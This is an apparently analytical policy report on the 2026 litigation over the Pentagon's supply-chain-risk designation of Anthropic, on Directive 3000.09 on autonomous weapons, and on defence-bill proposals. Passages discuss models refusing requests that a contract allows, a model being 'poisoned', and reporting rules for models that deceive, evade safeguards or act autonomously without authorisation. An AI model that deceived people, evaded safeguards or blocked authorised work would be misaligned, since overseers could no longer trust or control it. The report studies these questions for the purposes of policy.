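Michael signed a four-page risk memo on 2 March, one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. In the memo, Michael called Claude a "black box" that a hostile supplier could alter or disable during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, sought an approval role in operations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and told him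 "we are very close here".

### Two statutes, two definitions

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had invoked two supply chain laws. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company that receives an exclusion notice under the 2018 statute must challenge it directly in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic brought its other claims, including those about the social media posts, before Lin in San Francisco.

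| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | In a defence authorisation act that Congress debated in 2010 | In the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious introduction of an unwanted function, or other acts that "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious introduction of an unwanted function, extraction of data, or other acts that "manipulate" a product |
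| Feared result | Someone can spy on, deny, disrupt or degrade the system | Someone can spy on, deny, disrupt or manipulate the product's function or use |
| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost, 25 September 2026 |

The two definitions share most of their wording, so the case depended on the few words that differ. Suppose Anthropic trained its next model to refuse to control weapons and told the Pentagon so in writing. Calling this subversion by an adversary would be a stretch, because Anthropic is a domestic company that wants the Pentagon's business and would have hidden nothing. But Anthropic would have designed the model not to do something its customer wants. "Any person" plainly includes Anthropic, and "manipulate" can be read to include that design choice.

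Both statutes also require the official to find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the posts and the § 3252 designation with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. Anthropic won on four of its five claims, although Lin dismissed parts of those claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

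To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that refusing a contract term is not speech. Lin replied that Amodei had argued in public about the limits of AI in war and surveillance, a matter of public concern. She relied mainly on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo, Michael counted the company's conduct in the press as part of the risk.

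The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Its best point was that it had not punished Anthropic during years of campaigning for AI safety, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected the clause. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, this does not explain why the same limits had caused no trouble for two years, or why Michael was still close to a deal after the designation. Lin concluded that the government had been negotiating with Anthropic in private while punishing it in public. Her inference is very strong for the ban on all commercial activity, which makes little sense as a security measure. It is weaker for the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, because Hegseth had made the clause a general requirement in January and Anthropic's refusal alone could have ended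 the relationship.

The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause ordinarily requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit held that the government must disclose its unclassified evidence before acting unless it can show a particular need for urgency.

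Lin found that a hearing would have mattered, because Michael's main fear was mistaken. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic can only supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. On 17 March Michael had sworn that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and the government then argued that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin answered that the Pentagon decides whether to install a future version, so nothing prevented it from hearing Anthropic first.

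**Administrative law.** The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become a potential saboteur by arguing openly about its contract. The Pentagon had skipped steps required by Congress and the Pentagon's own regulations. Hegseth did not discuss less intrusive measures in his six letters to congressional committees. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so while he was negotiating with the company. Lin inferred that officials had assembled the record to justify a decision Hegseth had already announced. She also found that the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully under a separate provision on agency sanctions when they ordered staff to stop using Claude.

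Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to drop a supplier. Judge Lin rejected this because the company had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only in passing, and because the Supreme Court does not treat a claim that a president exceeded a statute as a constitutional claim. Anthropic defeated the order on retaliation and due process grounds instead. The same order would be harder to challenge if a president gave proper notice first and did not insult the company.

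Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Her ruling did not affect the other designation. A law firm told contractors in a note on Mondaq that the designation was "no longer in effect", but this was true only of the one under § 3252.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had already refused, on 8 April, to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The Congressional Research Service mistakenly wrote later that month that this order had undone Lin's injunction. The two orders concerned different statutes, and Lin's injunction stayed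 in force until her final ruling.

At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, 2026). The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented.

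Katsas began with Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent it from performing certain tasks. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the court, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority therefore concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

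The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports more AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. In Katsas's view, the president and the secretary are responsible for balancing the competing risks.

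Henderson disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the definition. That sentence is almost certainly missing a "not", because the argument as written would be an odd reason to dissent.

There is a good textual argument for a narrow reading, whether or not it is the one she used. "Manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and "otherwise" links it to them. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. On that reading, manipulation means some kind of improper interference, and a supplier that openly sells a product with known limits has not interfered with anything. The majority's side can reply that Congress had the 2010 definition available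 and chose broader words. It is hard to see what the change achieved if "any person" who "manipulates" a product still has to act like a saboteur.

### Why the results differ

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings are compatible on the statutes. Anthropic won under § 3252 because nobody had shown that it was likely to act as a hostile saboteur, but the majority reads § 4713 as not requiring the Pentagon to show that.

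The judges' readings of the facts are harder to reconcile. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the two limits on Pentagon work existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit emphasised the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, which can make it refuse requests that the contract allows. The refusal that Lin describes happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. This is modest evidence that Claude Gov would obstruct a military operation. The D.C. Circuit majority's argument depends more on how Anthropic could change the next version than on anything it had done to the current one.

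The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. This is partly because Lin reviewed a much wider set of actions, including Trump's post and the ban on contractors' private dealings, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 statute. A refused contract term explains the exclusion much better than it explains the ban. But Hegseth made both supply chain findings on 3 March, in the same dispute, so the difference in scope does not fully explain why Lin found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit did not. The appeals judges were already leaning towards the contract explanation in April, when they gave Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the decision in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

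On due process, the ruling is in tension with the same court's decision on Hesai five weeks earlier. The 2018 statute may explain the difference, because it allows an agency with an urgent national security need to act first and hear the supplier afterwards. Anthropic did later get a hearing of a kind. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a 4 June letter in which the company told the court that it had received the government's decision on reconsideration.

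### A supplier that builds limits into its product

Every major commercial developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulating the product whenever a refusal gets in the Pentagon's way, the 2018 statute covers all of them. OpenAI says it does not supply models without safety training, and its classifiers can block requests. The Pentagon has not excluded OpenAI, which accepted the clause, but on the majority's reasoning OpenAI's good intentions would not protect it if its relationship with the Pentagon worsened. That gives a supplier a strong reason to remove a limit before anyone objects to it.

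The government has a serious argument for its position. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A missile manufacturer cannot build its views on targets into the missile, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse certain orders, and testers may not find every case in which it will. Lin reasoned that all such models are black boxes and that nothing about Anthropic's technology made it riskier than its competitors'. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Anthropic was the supplier that had announced which uses it would not support.

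Anthropic's reply to that is also strong. A customer can plan around a limit it knows about. Undeclared limits are more dangerous in an operation, and a rule that penalises disclosure will produce more of them. Reported government behaviour also undercuts the claim that Anthropic could not be trusted. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, its newer model, and news reports cited by Lin said the Pentagon's own National Security Agency was beginning to deploy it.

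The dispute over less intrusive measures is more practical. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, or kept the version it had already tested and declined the next one. It argued that ordinary procurement powers would not keep Claude out of its subcontractors' work. This is a real concern, since the Pentagon got much of its access to Claude through Palantir. Lin replied that Michael had never raised this in his memo and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, so it might not have stopped a subcontractor from using the ordinary commercial Claude. Section 4713 closes that gap. Given the majority's deference, a secretary who uses it may not have to explain in much detail why milder measures would fail.

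Both courts reviewed how the government treated a supplier. Neither statute gave the judges a way to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon, or whether the government should use it for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could sue because it stood to lose money and its right to bid, but the people whom Amodei said he wanted to protect had no part in either case.

### Where the litigation stands

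ETV Bharat reports that, after the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work, while other federal agencies can still buy them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In mid-November the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing and had recorded no decision on rehearing and no settlement. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction is before the Ninth Circuit, which paused it at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. If the full D.C. Circuit adopts a narrower reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon will lose its remaining designation and have to rely on ordinary procurement powers or ask Congress for new ones. If it leaves the ruling in place, other agencies will have a precedent for using the 2018 statute against a supplier whose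 model refuses their requests.

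## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the order to update it

The Pentagon reportedly promised the companies that signed agreements with it in May 2026, after it had excluded Anthropic, that it would follow its existing policy on autonomous weapons. That policy is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and President Trump has since ordered another update. The directive is public, but officials and commentators have misdescribed it.

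### Who selects the target

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as a person keeps control over which targets to attack. This category includes many fire-and-forget missiles.

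An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, but it must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not a class of target. If a munition is sent to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, the weapon selects the targets and is therefore autonomous.

This test does not depend on how advanced the software is. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys radar emitters, dates from the early 1990s and arguably meets the definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the 2023 version. A program that picks a target still cannot be the operator, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

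The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons. It would not cover a frontier model that broke into an enemy network without anyone approving each step, however much damage followed.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Its standard for designers is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances.

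Other provisions partly define the phrase. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A commander who chooses a stretch of coast, a two-hour period and a type of warship, and then launches a weapon that has passed its tests, may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody sees the ship before the weapon hits it.

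In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text contains no such rule, although the official may have been describing practice. Just Security wrongly reads the directive as showing that the United States does not currently authorise offensive autonomous weapons. The text sets out how to get such a weapon authorised, but doesn't show whether anyone has done so. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress receives an annual report on approvals, but the public does not have a list.

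The directive's wording also affects OpenAI's published clause on autonomous weapons, which applies only where law or policy requires human control. The directive does not require human control of autonomous weapons, so the clause forbids nothing under this policy.

### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the decision on development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the decision on fielding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the Anthropic dispute, currently holds the research and engineering post.

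Before development, the officials verify that commanders will be able to exercise judgment, that the weapon will keep within limits of time and area, and that the designers have accounted for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that tests are complete, operators are trained, controls are usable, a full legal review is done, and a system is in place to monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data and use. Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so the Pentagon cannot avoid this review by buying through an other transaction agreement. Companies can still do a good deal of work before the development review, which for smaller programmes comes only after the preliminary design review.

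Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attack, provided that they fire only at equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

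These weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on design and testing.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the human judgment requirement or the testing rules, so an urgent weapon must still formally satisfy both, but without the senior officials' check that it does.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) shows how the last rewrite changed these rules.

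| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised weapons defending crewed bases and platforms; they may not select people as targets | Supervised weapons that fire only at equipment, now including networked defence and the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
| Armed drones that lose their radio link | Designers of exempt semi-autonomous weapons must ensure that the drone does not then select new targets | No equivalent rule |
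| Artificial intelligence | No separate provisions | Ethical principles, robustness tests, proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Changed versions of an approved weapon | No explicit rule on a new senior review | New senior review if the changes are substantial |
| Waiver | Requested by the reviewing officials; cannot cover the legal review | Any one of four officials may request it; no such exception, but a separate provision still requires a legal review |

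The 2023 rewrite loosened some rules and tightened others. Dropping the lost-link rule matters less than it seems, because a drone designed to choose new targets after losing contact is autonomous and needs the senior review. The rule mattered more for drones that were not supposed to choose new targets, because it required designers to guard against that failure. Designers now have only the general duty to make failures unlikely.

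NOTUS reported that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI, but the 2023 text does so in several places.

### A drone with a general-purpose model on board

The Army might want to send an attack drone after mobile air-defence launchers in a jammed area, where it would lose its radio link. A small general-purpose model on board would compare the camera image with a description the operator typed before launch, and the flight software would attack whatever the model picked out. The Russian developers whom Anthropic reported in September were working on a similar design.

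The operator has named a class of target, so the drone is autonomous. It would also be autonomous if a conventional image classifier did the same job. If the operator instead picked out one launcher on a screen and the model only kept the camera on it, the drone would be semi-autonomous and would need no senior review.

None of the exemptions applies, because the drone attacks instead of defending. The Army therefore needs both approvals. It would also need them if it put the model into a drone it already had, because that would make a non-autonomous weapon autonomous.

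The directive incorporates AI principles that call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. The Army can meet this requirement by defining the use as finding launchers and testing that, whatever else the model can do. The transparency rule, which requires designers to use appropriate technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, is harder to meet. Developers seldom disclose all the data behind a frontier model, and publishing the weights does not disclose it. A strict reading of the rule would exclude most general-purpose models from weapons, but "appropriate" and "relevant" leave room for a more lenient one. No public decision shows which reading the reviewers use.

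The reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Army could itself retrain a model with published weights, but it would depend on the supplier to retrain a closed one.

The directive has rules for changes to an approved weapon, which matter when a developer releases a new version of its model. Further testing must show that a change has not degraded critical safety features. A variant needs a new senior review if its "system algorithms", missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. But the directive has no criterion for when new weights in the same kind of model amount to a substantial change. An engineer could reasonably call the result the same algorithm, retrained. Treating it that way is risky, because two versions of Claude differed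 enormously in how often they marked targets in the Vals test. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but only when the service or agency concerned requests it. The service that wants the new version therefore, in effect, makes the first decision about whether it needs approval.

The directive also applies only to the Pentagon's own organisations, so any duty on a supplier to announce an update has to come from the contract. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 helps with its rule against unapproved material changes. The Army would then know about the new version, but the rule would not oblige it to repeat the senior review.

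Hegseth's 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement creates the opposite pressure, because two rounds of senior review would be hard to fit into a month. A programme office that has to comply with both rules has a strong reason to classify each new version as an insubstantial change.

With a general-purpose model, an operator can change the kind of target in seconds by typing "trucks" or "armed men" in place of "air-defence launchers". Earlier weapons did not have this problem, because giving a conventional classifier a new kind of target usually means collecting images and retraining it, which leaves a record of engineering work. The directive in effect forbids such a change, because commanders must use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval. But unless the Army had built a lock into the drone, only discipline would prevent it.

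The directive covers weapons that refuse to fire in much less detail. Its glossary treats minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, so reviewers look mainly for weapons that would attack the wrong thing. In the Anthropic dispute, officials worried about a model whose supplier had trained it to refuse. The general requirement that a weapon work as anticipated would apply to such a model, but no provision requires reviewers to check for trained refusals.

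### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026 (the Arms Control Association reported 6 June). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*). According to Small Wars Journal, the annual reviews are also meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The order otherwise appears to leave the content of the update to the Pentagon.

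The memorandum's other aims, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), include faster adoption, the use of commercial and open-source technology, and systems that are robust and controllable. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth objecting that a 90-day deadline, combined with the aim of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", left too little time to analyse the risks (Gallego, 2026). He warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. The United States could also lose its bases or overflight rights after an accident, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one.

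That last argument is his most original, and it does not depend on sympathy for arms control. It also applies well to general-purpose models, because an enemy can study a published model before meeting it in battle. But Gallego wrote before any draft was public, so his letter describes what a bad update could do and is not evidence that the Pentagon was preparing one. He put six questions to Hegseth, including whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's main buyer of autonomous systems, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS he had received no answer.

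Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 rewrite as a Pentagon official under President Biden, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the drafters had made the text adaptable to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

### What should count as the weapon

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the update will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Officials still picture a drone or a missile, but the software that gathers sensor data, chooses targets and assigns drones to them may soon make the lethal decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a definition covering any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one.

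The current text may already cover command software that chooses a truck and sends a drone to hit it with nobody involved. The drone is not semi-autonomous, because no operator selected the truck and software cannot be an operator. If the software and the drone together form one weapon system, that system is autonomous and needs the senior review. If they are separate systems, officials could argue that the software is not a weapon and the drone merely follows instructions. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define "weapon system". Adding a sentence stating that command software is part of the weapon it directs would settle the question without a new definition of autonomy.

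CSIS also makes a broader proposal, that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include a model that only summarises intelligence for an analyst. The three reviewing officials could not examine every such program, and it would be odd for CSIS to want them to, since it also urges the Pentagon to experiment faster and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Its narrower proposal is better. It leaves out software that recommends a target for a person to approve, which the directive treats as compatible with a semi-autonomous weapon.

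Just Security prefers to refine the existing terms, starting with "specific target group". In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. The directive is more helpful here than Just Security suggests, because it expressly says that a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank", is not a specific group. A drone that can recognise the same individual tanks is still attacking what the operator selected, while one that can recognise only the model has started to select targets itself. The update could usefully state this and specify how long an operator's selection remains valid.

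Just Security also urges the Pentagon to decide where "agentic" systems fit, meaning AI that plans and carries out several steps with little supervision. This request is more pressing for frontier models because companies already sell such systems, and an agent can move from advising to acting when someone connects it to another program. That change does not automatically alter a weapon's category under the directive, because whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends partly on what its designers intended. Just Security notes that some existing weapons can operate autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find and track targets by themselves, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack.

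### Three months after the deadline

As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public update to the directive and no public report that the Pentagon had missed the deadline. The Pentagon may have issued a new text without announcing it, or kept it internal, although it cleared both the 2012 and 2023 versions for public release. Without a public update to compare with the 2023 text, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether a new version would confirm Gallego's fears.

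Meanwhile, Hegseth announced a plan on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, with "service-like authorities" over matters such as acquisition. In their memo of 30 November, they write that Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not legislate. Vincent does not mention a revised directive.

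The new command would expose a gap in the 2023 directive that is unrelated to AI. The directive makes the military services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for designing weapons properly, testing them and submitting them for senior review. Its provisions for other combatant commands mainly cover the use of weapons developed by others. A new command with its own power to develop drones would still need the senior approvals, but the directive would not clearly make its commander responsible for the testing that comes before them. The gap matters because of the money involved. According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027.

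### Whether a yearly review would solve the problem

An annual review would be much more frequent than past updates. Between 2012 and 2023 the Pentagon changed the directive only once, in 2017, to update titles and references. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology is outdated within six months, so by his estimate even a yearly review would be too infrequent.

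Rounds is probably too pessimistic about this directive. Horowitz's claim that it is adaptable holds up fairly well for the drone, since the categories, the two approvals and the testing rules all cover a kind of model that few people had in mind in January 2023. An individual approval goes out of date much faster, because it rests on tests of one version of one model. If the reviewers approve the drone in July and the developer replaces the model in September, revising the directive the following June would come too late to help. A more useful change would be a rule that new weights count as a change to the system's algorithms. The service would have to repeat the approved tests before installing them, and the drone would go back to the senior officials if the results shifted by more than a stated margin. The Pentagon would need to write that rule only once. It would slow the adoption of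 new models, although the directive already encourages automated testing, which could limit the delay.

Frequent revision has drawbacks. Each review could remove safeguards as well as add them, and suppliers whose contracts refer to "existing" policy would have to work out every year what they had been promised. Reviews also need staff, and the Pentagon's understaffed office for responsible AI is unlikely to get more, according to GAO findings reported by KJZZ.

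The directive works like law for programme managers and field commanders, who have to follow it, but it does not restrain the Pentagon's leadership in the same way. Deputy secretaries approved both the 2012 and 2023 versions, and the deputy secretary also grants waivers, so the same office can issue the rule and excuse people from it. Hegseth can have the directive rewritten, and the president has now ordered a rewrite. If the directive were revoked, the law of war would still bind American forces, but the requirement for two senior approvals would end.

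Horowitz's trust in the military's self-interest reasonably answers part of this worry. Commanders do not want weapons that attack their own troops, so they have a reason to follow the directive without outside enforcement. That interest protects foreign civilians less well, and it weakens when leaders decide that moving slowly is the greater danger, as Hegseth did in his January strategy. Horowitz also sees a role for Congress in guaranteeing that people make the decision to use force, and the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would write some of the directive's testing and reporting rules into law.

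## The attempt in Congress to write limits into the 2027 defence bill

Two existing laws require the Pentagon to inform Congress about its autonomous weapons, but neither limits those weapons or sets the contents of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on them. Section 251 of the 2024 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires a report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The notification requirement matters now because President Trump ordered a new directive by early September 2026 and none has been published. If the Pentagon has adopted one, it has to notify only Congress, so the defence committees may already know.

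In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to fill that gap through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets policy and authorises spending for most defence work. The House version is H.R. 8800 and the Senate version is S. 4784, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

### What the committee approved

Senators Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, both Democrats, introduced a bill on military AI on 8 June. Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that largely follows it. The Republican majority included that language in the base text, along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee approved the full defence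 bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

The text takes over the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then goes into more detail:

- Human operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end its operation.
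- A fail-safe must let them take manual control.
- The system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
- It must comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.
- The Pentagon's operational test office must ensure that it works as anticipated in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
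- Nobody may use autonomy or AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The text would also put the directive's senior review into law. This may be its most important effect, because a defence secretary can now abolish the review by rewriting the directive, but under the bill would need an act of Congress. However, Arms Control Today notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

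The supervision rule may be the hardest to meet. The Army drone that hunts air-defence launchers after jamming has cut its radio link would be unlawful if the bill requires an operator who can step in throughout the flight. It might be lawful if a commander can satisfy the rule by setting limits before launch, and the drone breaks off by itself when it reaches them. The committee's enthusiasm for these weapons supports the lenient reading, but the requirement for manual control supports the strict one.

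### Rules for weapons and rules for models

Most of these items suit a machine that fires, since terminating an engagement or taking manual control means little for a chatbot that drafts a list of targets. The nuclear ban covers general-purpose models most clearly, because it applies to a decision, and any software might be involved in making that decision. The record-keeping rule and the incident repository could also cover a model, depending on how broadly the Pentagon interprets them.

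Keeping a record of a model's "logic" would be difficult. A programmer can log the rule that made a conventional program choose a truck as a target. With a frontier model, the Army could save the image, the operator's instruction, the model's version and its answer. It could also ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation might not match the computation that produced it. The saved records would still help investigators, who could run the same inputs through the old and new versions after an accident.

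Writing the directive's review into law would also carry over its unclear treatment of model updates, unless the final bill says whether a new version of a model needs a new review.

Other parts of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) deal directly with models. The AI sections cover security standards for the Pentagon's AI agents, "alternative models" for its generative AI platform, sourcing requirements for AI outputs, and a "functional bill of materials" (a bill of materials lists a product's components). They also cover competition in AI procurement, biosecurity requirements for certain models, and assessments of how AI affects the skills of troops and staff. Judging by their titles, these sections mainly concern how the Pentagon buys, secures and studies models. The section on alternative models is a sensible response to the Anthropic dispute, since a department with several working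 models depends less on any one supplier. No title mentions retesting a model after its developer replaces it.

### What the other bills would have added

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 2 June. The bill explicitly covers frontier models. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report theft of model weights or tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised autonomous action. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The reporting rules would extend to existing contracts and to "other agreement[s]", which should include the other transaction agreements the Pentagon used in 2025. The clause that the General Services Administration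 adopted in September also sets a 72-hour deadline, but for incidents that affect government data, whereas Gillibrand's bill covers the model's own behaviour.

The weak point of Gillibrand's proposal is its definition of "frontier". A model counts only if the defence secretary designates it as having significant national security relevance, so if the secretary designated nothing, the reporting duty would cover no models. A technical threshold written into the statute would not depend on the secretary, but it would go out of date.

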